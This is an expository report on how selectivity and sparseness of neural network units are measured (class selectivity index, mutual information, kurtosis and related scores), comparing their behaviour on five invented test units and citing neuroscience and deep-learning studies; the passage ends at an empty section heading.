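# Selectivity and Sparseness Measures for Neural Network Units, and Where They Disagree

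## What selectivity and sparseness measure

An artificial neural network consists of many simple computing units joined by adjustable connections. To find out what a network has learned, researchers often start with single units. They show the network a large set of inputs, record how strongly one unit responds to each, and summarize the responses in a single number. A high number should mean that the unit responds narrowly, to a few inputs or to inputs of one kind. Most of the formulas come from systems neuroscience, which studies how groups of nerve cells represent the world and control behaviour.

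Neuroscientists have started by studying single cells for over a century, as Leavitt and Morcos recount in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), and the approach has earned several Nobel Prizes. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical picture of a neuron as a feature detector, a cell that stays almost silent until something close to its preferred pattern appears.

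Researchers measured selectivity and sparseness to learn whether the activity of one individually meaningful cell represents an object, or whether only the pattern across a whole population does. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) describes two extremes. In a local code, each item has its own unit, as each letter has its own key on a keyboard. Learning from such a code is fast, but N units can represent only N items, and nothing learned about one item carries over to another. In a dense code, about half the units are active at any time. N units can then represent up to 2<sup>N</sup> items, but learning is slow and memories interfere heavily with each other. Földiák argues that the cortex compromises with a sparse code, in which each item activates a relatively small subset of cells, and testing this claim requires a numerical measure of sparseness.

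Neural network researchers inherited both the formulas and the dispute. Some report units that detect whole objects, while others find few such units. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) traces part of the disagreement to the measures, which gave conflicting estimates of selectivity for the same units.

### Units, responses and the activation table

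A unit is one neuron or, in a convolutional network, one channel. A convolutional layer applies each small filter at many positions of the image, producing a map of values that are high wherever the filter's feature occurs. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier used in much of this research, has 96 filters in its first layer, each 11 by 11 pixels and applied every four pixels, and 256 in its fifth. All positions in a map share one filter and differ only in the patch of image they cover, so scoring them separately would make little sense. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats the whole map as one unit and averages over its positions. Leavitt and Morcos do the same, and specify that they use the values after the layer's non-linearity, the simple function applied to each raw filter output.

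A unit's response to an input is then a single number, either the neuron's output or the channel's average. Averaging can make a channel look weak when it responds strongly to a small object in one corner. For example, a map in AlexNet's fifth layer has 13 by 13 positions, and a value of 10 at one position with zeros elsewhere averages to about 0.06, the same as a value of 0.06 at every position. Taking the maximum instead would count the strong response in full but ignore how much of the image the feature fills.

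The activation table is a grid of responses with one row per unit and one column per stimulus. Most measures use a single row, which holds one unit's responses to many stimuli. Sparseness along a row is called lifetime sparseness, and sparseness down a column (many units, one stimulus) is called population sparseness. Neuroscience papers often swap the rows and columns. In *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) arranged their recordings from a high-level visual area of the monkey brain with 806 photographs as rows and 674 neurons as columns, so their "columnwise" analysis corresponds to reading along a row here.

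### Sparseness needs no labels, selectivity does

Sparseness describes how unevenly a unit responds across the stimuli in its row. It is high when the unit gives large values to a few stimuli and almost nothing to the rest, and low when it gives them all much the same value. It depends only on the values, regardless of their order. Selectivity describes whether the unit's strong responses correspond to a category, such as faces or buses, so measuring it requires a label for every column.

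Shuffling a unit's responses across pictures can remove its selectivity without changing its sparseness. For example, in a set of ten classes with 100 pictures each, a unit might respond with 1 to every picture of one class and 0 to all the others. Randomly reassigning its 1,000 responses to the pictures still leaves 100 ones and 900 zeros, so every measure of the unit's sparseness stays the same. But the ones now fall on about ten pictures from each class, so the unit is no longer selective for any one class.

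Földiák similarly argues that what a code's components stand for matters much more than how sparse they are. A code could represent each item with a randomly chosen subset of units or with units that stand for the item's meaningful features, and the two schemes could be equally sparse. Only the second would give similar items similar codes, which the system needs to generalize sensibly to new items.

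Real neurons can also be selective without being very sparse. In *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, Rolls and Tovee (1995) tested 14 neurons in the temporal visual cortex of two macaques with 23 pictures of faces and 45 of other things. They chose neurons that responded more than twice as strongly to the best face as to the best non-face, a criterion that needs labels. On average, the neurons' firing carried 0.39 bits of information about which of 20 faces the monkey had seen, but only 0.07 bits about which of 20 other pictures it had seen. Yet their sparseness averaged 0.65 on a scale where 1 means a neuron fires at the same rate to everything, which Rolls and Tovee interpreted as a rather distributed representation.

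Labeling stimuli requires choices. Four of the pictures without a full-size face contained small figures of people, and some of the neurons responded to those figures, so the experimenters separated these four from the true non-faces in part of the analysis. For a network trained to classify images, the labels already exist, so a selectivity score normally refers to the classes that the network learned to tell apart. Such a score can miss selectivity for other features. A unit could respond to stripes with perfect consistency and still look unselective, because no class consists of all and only the striped things. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they examined selectivity only for classes, not for other features.

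Researchers use "selectivity" and "sparseness" inconsistently. Lehky and colleagues use "selectivity" for how unevenly one neuron responds to different images, without using labels. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*, which compares two recording methods, likewise measures "selectivity" with a formula for lifetime sparseness. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, prefer "sparseness" for populations and "selectivity" for single neurons, and find the term "lifetime sparseness" somewhat confusing. In deep learning, "class selectivity" means how much a unit's responses differ between labelled classes. This report uses "sparseness" for the property that can be measured without labels and "selectivity" for the one that requires them, whichever word a source uses.

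### From recordings to networks

Neuroscientists needed scores that would work on limited data, because an electrode picks up few cells and an animal will look at a screen for only so long. Földiák points out a resulting bias. An experimenter who cannot find what a cell responds to gives up and moves on to the next one, so the most narrowly tuned cells drop out of the sample. It is just as easy to overestimate selectivity, since a cell that responded to one picture out of fifty might have responded to many others that the experimenter did not show. Lehky and colleagues kept every cell they could reliably isolate, whatever its responses, but they concede that they would still have missed any cell that never fired spontaneously and did not respond to the pictures shown while the electrode advanced.

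These limits have since eased considerably. Karantzas and colleagues analysed 453 neurons from V1, the first visual area of the macaque cortex, and 394 from V4, a mid-level area, using 7,500 to 15,000 different images in each session. Recording time still limited the number of images, so they trained network models to predict each neuron's firing and ran the models on 1.2 million images. The models predicted 98% of the V1 neurons well enough for comparison, but only 52% of the V4 neurons. For these neurons, sparseness computed from predicted responses correlated with sparseness computed from recorded responses at 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4, which makes the models useful guides to the neurons but not replacements for them.

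An artificial network's activation table can include every unit and every image. Gale and colleagues ran all of the roughly 1.3 million photographs in the ImageNet training collection through AlexNet, but kept only the 721,536 that the network classified correctly. For lack of time, they also analysed only about 90% of the units in one layer and roughly 60% in two others.

Even with a complete table, a score still depends on which stimuli were used. Rolls and Tovee's neurons averaged 0.33 over all 68 pictures and 0.60 over the faces alone, on a version of their scale that corrects for background firing. The score of a neuron or network unit therefore applies only to the stimulus set used to measure it.

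A neuron's firing varies from one showing of a picture to the next, so experimenters repeat each picture and average the responses. These averages cannot resolve very low firing rates. In Lehky and colleagues' example, one spike in ten showings of 140 milliseconds is a rate of 0.7 spikes per second, and the experiment cannot distinguish lower rates from zero. A unit in a trained network in ordinary test mode gives the same output every time it receives the same image, so a recorded zero means its output for that image is actually zero.

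Several of the formulas assume that responses are never negative. Firing rates meet that condition, but changes in firing rate may not. Many neurons fire at some background rate when there is nothing to see (20 spikes per second for one of Rolls and Tovee's cells, 3.7 for another), so the experimenter must decide whether to score the rate itself or its change from the background. When Rolls and Tovee subtracted the background and set any negative result to zero, the average over all pictures fell from 0.65 to the 0.33 given above. They put more weight on the uncorrected figure, partly because in models of neuronal networks a synapse receives the whole rate, including the background. An experimenter who subtracts the background without setting negatives to zero must change the formula. *Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity*, a study of mouse visual cortex,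 uses a version that takes absolute values.

In networks, whether a unit's response can be negative depends on the non-linearity. Image classifiers usually use the ReLU, or rectified linear function, which replaces every negative value with zero. Morcos and colleagues used it in every layer except the output. Responses after a ReLU are therefore never negative, like firing rates. Responses before it can take either sign, and GELU, a smoother function common in language models, lets small negative values through. A measure used on responses of either sign may also be unsuitable for responses that are never negative. Foldiak and Endres noted in 2008 that kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, had proved useful only for model neurons that could respond negatively, and they were unsure whether it made sense for realistic firing rates.

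### Five test units

When two measures conflict on a row from a real network, it is hard to tell which is wrong because nobody knows the right score in advance. Invented units are easier to judge. The five below respond to 1,000 images, with 100 in each of ten classes, A to J.

| Unit | Class A (100 images) | Classes B to J (900 images) |
|---|---|---|
| One-image | 1 for a single image, 0 for the other 99 | 0 |
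| Whole-class | 1 | 0 |
| Raised-baseline | 1 | 0.9 |
| Two-class | 1 | 1 for all of class B, 0 for classes C to J |
| Partial-class | 1 for 60 images, 0 for the other 40 | 0.5 for 300 images spread over the nine classes, 0 for the other 600 |

The one-image unit is the narrowest possible case. If class A is "butterfly", this unit responds to one photograph of a butterfly and to no other butterfly. The whole-class unit is what most people imagine a butterfly detector to be. It is also a localist unit, meaning that it responds more to every member of a class than to any non-member.

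The raised-baseline unit is one too, though it hardly looks like it. It responds strongly to everything and a little more strongly to class A. Its closest counterparts in the brain are the many neurons Karantzas and colleagues found in V1 and V4 whose firing rates rise and fall around an elevated background rate.

How odd the two-class unit seems depends on the classes. If A is "school bus" and B is "trolleybus", the unit may well respond to buses in general, a category that the labels split. If B is "teapot", that explanation doesn't work. But only the name of B differs between the two cases, so any score computed from the responses and labels is the same.

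The partial-class unit's strongest responses are all to class A images, but it does not respond at all to 40 others in the class. For every image that produces a response of 1, five images from other classes produce a response of 0.5.

Readers may find it useful to rank the five units by intuition, from most to least selective, and write the order down. Most will probably put the whole-class unit near the top. The one-image unit is harder to place, because a response from it guarantees that the image is in class A, but the lack of a response gives almost no information about the class. The raised-baseline unit may be harder still, because a threshold at 0.95 would sort all 1,000 images correctly even though the unit's response to a butterfly is only a ninth larger than its response to anything else.

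## The class selectivity index

The class selectivity index compares a unit's average response to its best class with its average response to all other classes. Morcos and colleagues introduced it to deep learning in 2018. They modelled it on the selectivity indices of systems neuroscience and cite *The orientation and direction selectivity of cells in macaque visual cortex* (De Valois, Yund and Hepler, 1982) as one example. Later studies have reused the formula, sometimes under the name CCMAS.

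### From opposite directions to all other classes

Many neurons in the visual cortex fire more when something moves in one direction than in the opposite one. Neuroscientists measure this preference by comparing the response to the preferred direction, P, with the response to the opposite or "null" direction, N. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, calculated 1 − N/P for 216 neurons in MT, a motion-processing area of the monkey cortex. The scores centred on about 1, so the typical neuron hardly responded to null-direction motion.

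Other laboratories divide the difference P − N by P + N instead of by P. A neuron that fires three times as much in its preferred direction as in the opposite one scores 0.67 when the divisor is P and 0.5 when it is P + N. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, warn readers to check which version a paper uses. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway*, a modelling study, calculates three versions, one of which first subtracts the response to a blank grey image.

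A category such as "chair" has no opposite, so experiments on categories need a different comparison. *Mouse prefrontal cortex represents learned rules for categorization* uses one such comparison, an index that runs from −1 to 1. For each cell, the experimenters took the average difference in firing between stimuli from different categories, subtracted the average difference between stimuli from the same category, and divided the result by the sum of the two averages. They counted a cell as category-selective if its index was above 0.1, because cells rarely passed that value before the mice had learned the categories.

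Morcos and colleagues kept the difference-over-sum form but replaced the response to the null direction with the mean response to all the other classes. The neuroscience index compares two conditions that the experimenter presented equally often, whereas theirs compares one class with an average over nine or 999 others, depending on the dataset. Several of the new index's weaknesses come from this change.

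### Computing the index

The calculation starts from the unit's response to each image (for a channel, the average over positions) and averages those responses over the images of each class. Let M be the highest class mean and m the mean over the remaining classes. Then

class selectivity index = (M − m) / (M + m).

For example, if a unit's mean response is 6 to buses, 3 to cups and 1 to cats, then M is 6, m is 2 and the index is 4/8, or 0.5. When responses are never negative, the index lies between 0 (all class means equal) and 1 (no response outside one class). Multiplying all of a unit's responses by the same positive number doesn't change the index, so it can be used to compare units with different response scales.

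Dividing the numerator and denominator by m gives the equivalent form (R − 1)/(R + 1), where R is the ratio M/m. An index of 0.5 means the unit responds three times as strongly to its best class as to the average of the others. An index of 0.9 means a ratio of 19, and 0.99 means a ratio of 199, so near the top of the scale a small increase in the index can correspond to a roughly tenfold increase in the ratio.

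A unit can also have a high index when its best class accounts for only a small share of its total activity. An index of 0.9 means that the unit's mean activity for its best class is 19 times its average for the other classes. If all classes are the same size, the best class accounts for about two thirds of the unit's activity when there are ten classes (19/28), but less than 2% when there are 1,000 (19/1,018).

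The index is 0/0 for a "dead" unit, one that never responds. Morcos and colleagues gave such units a score of 0, and Leavitt and Morcos get the same result by adding 10<sup>−7</sup> to the denominator. A dead unit therefore scores the same as one that responds strongly and equally to every class, and a layer with many dead units will have a low average even if its other units are selective.

### Scores of the five test units

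| Unit | Mean response to class A | Mean over other classes | Ratio R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-image | 0.01 | 0 | infinite | 1.0 |
| Whole-class | 1 | 0 | infinite | 1.0 |
| Two-class | 1 | 0.11 | 9 | 0.80 |
| Partial-class | 0.6 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0.57 |
| Raised-baseline | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.05 |

The one-image unit ties with the whole-class unit although it responds to only one of the 100 images in its class. Its mean response to that class is tiny, but its mean response to the other classes is zero. The index is 1 for any unit that responds only to images from one class, however few of them it responds to.

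The partial-class unit shows the same problem in a milder form. A unit that responded with exactly 0.6 to every class A image and 0.17 to everything else would also score 0.57, because the formula uses only the two means. The index therefore does not distinguish a moderate response to all images in a class from a full response to some of them.

The two-class unit scores 0.80 because the index averages its strong response to class B with zero responses to eight other classes. Adding more silent classes lowers this average and raises the score. A unit that responds equally to k of C classes and not at all to the rest scores (C − k)/(C + k − 2). With 1,000 classes, as in the standard ImageNet task, a two-class unit scores 0.998, and even a unit that responds equally to 100 classes scores 0.82. Recalculating the index with the second-best class in place of the best reveals such units, since the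 two-class unit also scores 0.80 for B. Gale and colleagues applied this check to AlexNet.

The raised-baseline unit ranks last, although it separates class A perfectly from the rest. Its responses are the whole-class unit's responses divided by ten, plus 0.9. The division has no effect on the index, but adding the constant lowers it from 1.0 to 0.05, because the constant increases the sum M + m and leaves the difference M − m unchanged. The low index fairly reflects how much of the unit's activity concerns one class, but it is badly misleading about the information the unit provides to the rest of the network, because the next layer can cancel a constant input by adjusting its biases (the fixed numbers that each unit adds to its input).

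For that second question, Britten and colleagues compared the full distributions of spike counts for the two directions instead of using an index of means. They calculated how often an observer who saw only those counts could tell which direction was which. For one example neuron, the observer would have been right 99% of the time when 12.8% of the dots on the screen moved together, and 51% of the time, close to chance, when 0.8% did. The same analysis of the raised-baseline unit gives 100%.

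Negative responses cause a different failure. Suppose a unit's mean is 1 for its best class and −0.5 for the others. The index is then 1.5/0.5, or 3. If the other mean is −1, the denominator is 0, and at −1.5 the index is −5, even though the unit separates its best class better than before. Neuroscientists have this problem when they record changes in a cell's fluorescence instead of its firing, because the changes can be negative. *Organization of Neural Population Code in Mouse Visual System* calculated the difference-over-sum index of direction selectivity for 26,186 cells and discarded 648 values below 0 and 1,561 above 2, about 8% of the total, but kept values between 1 and 2.

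Most studies of image classifiers avoid negative activations by measuring after a ReLU. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai et al., 2023) explicitly states the assumption that activations are non-negative. With GELU, a unit with a mean activation of 1 for its preferred class and −0.1 for all other classes would score 1.22, above the index's intended maximum of 1.

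### How choosing the best class inflates the score

The index defines the "best" class as the one with the highest mean in the data. With many classes, some class will have a high mean by chance, which raises the measured selectivity.

A unit that responds with 1 to a random 1% of images and 0 to the rest carries no information about class. If it is tested on 1,000 classes of 50 images, the size of ImageNet's validation set, each class contains on average 0.5 images that activate it. The chance that a particular class contains four or more is only about 0.16%, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 classes does is about 80%. The highest count is exactly four in roughly two cases out of three. The class with four then has a mean response of 4/50, or 0.08, against 0.01 for the others, so the ratio is 8 and the index is 7/9, or 0.78. The index is 0.71 if the highest count is three and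 0.82 if it is five.

The size of the bias depends on the number of images and on how often the unit responds. With 1,300 images per class, about as many as in ImageNet's training set, the class with the most hits typically has 26 where 13 are expected, and the index falls to 0.33. If the unit instead responds to a random half of the images, with 50 per class as before, the class with the most hits has about 36 and the index is 0.18. Chance alone therefore gives units that respond rarely a much higher index than units that respond often. If one layer has a higher average index than another, its units may simply be sparser.

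Mazurek and colleagues found the same effect in simulated neurons. They gave a model cell identical true responses to every orientation, added noise, and averaged ten trials per direction. The orientation index should have been 0 but came out at 0.58, because the analysis chose the angle with the largest noisy response as the preferred one. They favour a measure that treats each response as a vector pointing in the direction of its stimulus and takes the length of the vectors' sum, so that noise at different angles tends to cancel. This method does not apply to object classes, because they do not lie on a circle.

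Splitting the data removes this inflation. The researcher picks the best class using half of the images in each class, then calculates both means on the other half. For the random unit, the class picked typically has three hits among its 25 images in the first half, which would give an index of 0.85 if the means were calculated there too. In the second half, that class has an expected mean of 0.01, the same as every other class. Averaged over many such units, the two means are equal, so R is 1 and the index is 0. The whole-class unit still scores 1.0. The one-image unit loses its perfect score because its only response cannot be in both halves.

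The order of averaging matters. For a single random unit, the chosen class has no hits in the second half 78% of the time, which gives an index of −1, and one hit gives about 0.6. Averaging these scores over units would give roughly −0.6 instead of 0. Averaging the two means over many units first, then taking the contrast once, avoids this bias. To judge one unit, a researcher can shuffle the class labels many times, recompute the ordinary index each time, and check whether the real score exceeds the shuffled ones. The mouse experimenters used similar reasoning to set their threshold of 0.1, with untrained animals instead of shuffled labels.

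### Mutual information as a check

Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low index. A unit with a lot of information about every class can also have a low index. For example, a unit might respond with exactly 1 to every image of the first class, 2 to every image of the second, and so on up to 10. Its index is (10 − 5)/(10 + 5), or 0.33, well below the partial-class unit's 0.57, even though its response identifies the class of every image.

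To guard against this, they repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how many bits of uncertainty about the class a unit's response removes on average. With ten equally common classes, the uncertainty before seeing the response is log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 3.32 bits. The staircase unit just described removes all of it.

The whole-class unit removes much less. It responds one time in ten, which leaves no uncertainty. The other nine times it is silent, which leaves nine equally likely classes, an uncertainty of 3.17 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 2.85 bits, so the mutual information is 0.47 bits. By the same method, the two-class unit has 0.72 bits, the partial-class unit 0.25 (if its weaker responses fall evenly on the nine other classes) and the one-image unit 0.003. The raised-baseline unit has 0.47 bits, the same as the whole-class unit, because adding a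 constant does not change which responses go with which classes. The two-class unit scores highest on this measure, and the one-image unit, which tied for the highest score on the index, scores lowest.

The two measures also disagreed in real networks. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with and without batch normalization, which keeps each unit's inputs at a standard mean and spread during training. Batch normalization lowered the units' class selectivity but raised their mutual information. The researchers concluded that it discourages units that carry information about one class and encourages units that carry information about several. The results fit that conclusion, but the index would also fall if batch normalization merely made units respond to more images or raised their baselines.

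They mainly wanted to know whether selective units matter more to a network's performance, and tested this by setting units to zero one at a time. Neither the index nor mutual information was generally a good guide to a unit's importance, though the results for mutual information were a little less consistent, with some sign of a relationship in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 networks. The comparison with mutual information makes it unlikely that the finding came from the index's neglect of units with information about many classes. It is not evidence that the index measures information, and the batch normalization result suggests that the index does not.

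Mutual information also has drawbacks. Real responses are continuous, so the researcher usually has to sort them into bins, and the result depends on the bins. Small samples also inflate the estimate. For the random 1% unit, tested on 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, the estimate would be about 0.015 bits when the true value is zero. That error is small compared with the 9.97 bits needed to identify one class among 1,000, but it is nearly a fifth of the maximum for a unit that responds so rarely.

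### Uses and relatives

Leavitt and Morcos chose the index partly because it is differentiable, so a training algorithm can calculate how each small change to the network would raise or lower it. A network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures its errors. To control selectivity directly, Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index over the units of each layer and then over layers, multiplied the result by a constant, and subtracted it from the loss. Training then encourages selective units if the constant is positive and discourages them if it is negative.

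Training against an imperfect measure is risky because a network could in principle lower its index by raising its units' baselines, without losing any information about class. Leavitt and Morcos reduced this concern by confirming that their method also worked as intended on a second selectivity measure. During training they computed the index on each minibatch, the small group of images used for one update. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so a minibatch of a few hundred images contains only one or two per class, and chance must have considerably inflated the highest class mean. They report selectivity on the whole test set, where this effect is smaller.

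Leavitt and Morcos also used this method in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), where they describe class selectivity as a measure of how sparsely a network represents meaning. Networks trained to be less selective were more accurate on blurred or otherwise degraded images, by up to 4 percentage points on Tiny ImageNet, but more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause an error.

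Ranadive and colleagues tracked the index while training ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. The index rose sharply during the first pass through the training images. It then fell within three to five more passes in the early and intermediate layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers. Since the index depends on how often units respond as well as on what they respond to, a shuffled-label baseline at each stage would help to show how much of the rise and fall is due to class differences in the units' responses.

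*Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score, UnitMem, to find units that have memorized individual images. It replaces classes with single images, comparing a unit's response to its most activating training image with its mean response to all the others. Each response is averaged over randomly altered versions of the image, such as those used in training. Without the alterations, the one-image unit scores 1.0 and the whole-class unit 0.82, so UnitMem distinguishes two units that the class selectivity index cannot. But a unit that responded equally to 1% of all images would score 0.98, so a high score may show only that a unit responds rarely.

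Wang and colleagues provide better evidence by intervening in training. Training a chosen unit further on one image raised its UnitMem, and a training method that limits the influence of any single image lowered the average UnitMem. They also computed the ordinary class selectivity index on training images and called it ClassMem. Most units in a network trained without labels scored higher on UnitMem than on ClassMem, whereas most units in the later layers of a network trained with labels scored higher on ClassMem.

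Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, replaced the contrast between classes with one class's share of a neuron's response. They trained networks with one layer of 4,096 hidden neurons on artificial data from 25 clusters, which served as the classes. For each neuron, they calculated the mean squared response within each cluster, which they call activation energy, and divided one cluster's value by the sum over all 25. A neuron that responds equally to every cluster scores 1/25, or 0.04. Because the responses are squared, the score stays between 0 and 1 even when some responses are negative. They chose each neuron's cluster from its incoming weights rather than its largest response, which avoids the bias from selecting a class whose response is largest by chance.

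The energy share of class A is 1.0 for the one-image and whole-class units, 0.50 for the two-class unit, 0.44 for the partial-class unit and 0.12 for the raised-baseline unit, where an even spread would give 0.10. Like the class selectivity index, it can miss that a unit responds to only some members of a class, and adding a constant to a unit's responses can hide its selectivity. It works better for units that respond to several classes, because a unit that responds equally to two classes scores 0.50 whether there are ten classes or 1,000.

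The networks' scores varied greatly with the non-linearity. Among neurons whose weights pointed clearly to one cluster, the mean energy share was 0.65 with ReLU, 0.44 with GELU, and 0.945 with ReGLU, which multiplies a ReLU output by a second weighted sum of the inputs. These neurons made up only 16% of the active neurons with ReLU, compared with 78% with GELU and 44% with ReGLU, and the averages exclude the rest.

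## Kurtosis of a unit's responses

Excess kurtosis measures how much the variation in a unit's responses depends on a few extreme values. It doesn't use labels, so it is a measure of sparseness, although researchers often use it to look for selective units.

### Why the fourth power

The calculation starts by standardizing the unit's responses. From each response, subtract the unit's mean response, then divide by the standard deviation to get z. Then

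excess kurtosis = (mean of z<sup>4</sup>) − 3.

The kurtosis of a unit's responses is their fourth central moment divided by their squared variance, minus 3. The ratio is 3 for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so a Gaussian scores 0. Some papers don't subtract the 3, so their scores are 3 higher.

A response 0.5 standard deviations from the mean adds 0.06 to the sum of fourth powers, a response 2 standard deviations away adds 16, and a response 10 standard deviations away adds 10,000. For the whole-class unit, the 100 images of class A account for 99.9% of the sum. Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argues that kurtosis can be interpreted only as a measure of extreme values and reveals almost nothing about a distribution's peak, although textbooks used to describe it as "peakedness".

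Sparse-coding researchers applied kurtosis to simple model neurons that multiply each pixel of an image by a weight and add up the results. When the images are random noise, the sums are close to Gaussian, so the neuron's excess kurtosis is about 0. On patches of photographs, a neuron whose weights match an edge responds weakly to most patches and strongly, with either sign, to the few that contain such an edge, so its excess kurtosis is well above 0.

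Foldiak and Endres doubted that kurtosis made sense for real firing rates because they cannot be negative. A score of 0 does lose its meaning for such responses. A unit with Gaussian input scores 0 before a ReLU and 2.4 after it, although the ReLU has not made the unit any more selective. Neuroscientists have still used the measure on recordings. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* (Dong, Liu and Hu, 2017) reports a mean excess kurtosis of 3.50 and a median of 1.88 for the 674 monkey neurons that Lehky and colleagues recorded. The typical neuron therefore had a lighter tail than a Gaussian passed through a ReLU, and a minority with very high scores pulled up the mean.

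### Units that are either on or off

For a unit that responds with 1 to a fraction f of inputs and 0 to the rest, the score depends only on f. The mean is f and the variance is f(1 − f). The active inputs lie 1 − f above the mean and the others lie f below it, so the fourth central moment is

f(1 − f)<sup>4</sup> + (1 − f)f<sup>4</sup> = f(1 − f)[1 − 3f(1 − f)].

Dividing by the squared variance gives 1/(f(1 − f)) − 3, and subtracting 3 gives

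excess kurtosis = 1/(f(1 − f)) − 6.

| Fraction of inputs with a response | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 |
| 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.01 | 95 |
| 0.001 | 995 |

Swapping f and 1 − f doesn't change the kurtosis, so a unit that is silent on 10% of inputs and active on the other 90% also scores 5.1. Skewness distinguishes the two units because it averages z<sup>3</sup> instead of z<sup>4</sup>, and cubing preserves the sign of z. It is 2.7 for the unit that is active on 10% of inputs and −2.7 for the one that is silent on 10%.

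An on/off unit that is active on exactly half of the inputs has the lowest possible excess kurtosis, −2. *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* explains that such a distribution has no tails, since every value lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean. An on/off unit active on 30% of inputs has a skewed distribution and an excess kurtosis of −1.2, which contradicts the same article's claim that skewed distributions always have positive excess kurtosis.

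### Dependence on the sample

The highest kurtosis a sample can have depends on its size. Before subtracting 3, the kurtosis of n values cannot exceed n − 2 + 1/(n − 1), and a sample reaches this limit when all its values but one are equal (Cox 2010, *Speaking Stata*). The excess kurtosis is then about n − 5, so a unit that responds to only one image scores about 95 in a test with 100 images, 995 with 1,000 and 49,995 with 50,000. Scores from samples of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

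The score also depends on the mix of images. The whole-class unit scores 5.1 with ten equal classes, however many images each class contains. Adding 90 classes to which it does not respond raises its score to 95. With 1,000 classes, it scores 995, the same as a unit that responds to one image in 1,000.

The upper limit also biases kurtosis estimates downward for heavy-tailed distributions. Cox drew 10,000 samples of 50 values each from a strongly skewed lognormal distribution with a true kurtosis of about 114 (without subtracting 3). The samples' kurtosis averaged 11.8, and none could have exceeded 48. Vidmar and Vratanar (2025), in *Severe problems with kurtosis*, drew 100,000 samples from the same distribution at each of several sample sizes. Even with 1,000 values per sample, most samples gave a combination of skewness and kurtosis far from the true one. They conclude that a reliable estimate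 takes thousands of values, especially when the tails are heavy. A network can easily provide that many, but most animal experiments can't.

A single odd image can still distort the score, even with more data. If the two-class unit, which scores 0.25, gave a response of 10 to one of the 800 images outside its two classes, its score would rise to about 138.

### Scores of the five test units

| Unit | Its 1,000 responses | Excess kurtosis |
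|---|---|---|
| One-image | 1 once, 0 for 999 | 995 |
| Whole-class | 1 for 100, 0 for 900 | 5.1 |
| Raised-baseline | 1 for 100, 0.9 for 900 | 5.1 |
| Two-class | 1 for 200, 0 for 800 | 0.25 |
| Partial-class | 1 for 60, 0.5 for 300, 0 for 640 | 0.24 |

The one-image unit scores almost 200 times as high as the whole-class unit, although it misses 99% of its class. The two-class and partial-class units score nearly the same, for different reasons. The two-class unit responds too often for its response distribution to have much of a tail. The partial-class unit would score 11.7 if it gave only its 60 full responses, but its 300 weaker ones increase the standard deviation, so the full responses are fewer standard deviations from the mean.

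The raised-baseline unit and the whole-class unit have the same kurtosis because subtracting the mean removes any constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes any difference in scale. Their class selectivity indices were 0.05 and 1.0, respectively. The next layer can cancel a constant through its biases, so kurtosis better describes what the raised-baseline unit can pass on. Negative responses also don't cause the problems for kurtosis that they cause for the index. However, adding a constant leaves kurtosis unchanged only if the mean is subtracted, and the version tested in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) omits that step.

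Like any measure of sparseness, kurtosis stays the same when the responses are shuffled across images, so it doesn't show which inputs are in a heavy tail. A researcher who finds a unit with high kurtosis still has to look at the inputs in the tail or test them against labels.

### Responses of language-model neurons

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a neuron's row in the activation table has one entry per token. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five models trained from different random starting weights to find "universal" neurons, which respond to the same tokens in every model. Across 100 million tokens, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one medium-sized model passed their threshold for universality. These neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular letter,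 for example, and one responded to medical text.

Before the non-linearity, the universal neurons had very high skewness and kurtosis, while the others typically had values close to a Gaussian's. A universal neuron's input was usually negative and occasionally very positive, as expected of a neuron that detects one specific thing. Measuring before the non-linearity keeps the Gaussian a sensible reference point, and the positive skewness rules out neurons that are nearly always on.

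But Gurnee and colleagues selected neurons for universality and then measured their kurtosis, so we can't infer from their result how many high-kurtosis neurons are interpretable. They also found 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. If every text were 1,000 tokens long, an on/off neuron of this kind would score 995, whatever the texts were about.

*CRANE* (2026) uses kurtosis to find neurons that a multilingual model needs for one language. It replaces a neuron's responses with relevance scores, calculates their kurtosis separately for each language, and selects neurons whose scores are unusually concentrated in the target language. This comparison requires language labels, which kurtosis alone does not. The weakness is that a neuron relevant to one French sentence in 100 would have a very heavy tail in French, but a neuron equally relevant to every French sentence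 would have no heavy tail. The method treats the selected neurons as candidates and tests them by intervening on them.

### Kurtosis and preferred coordinates

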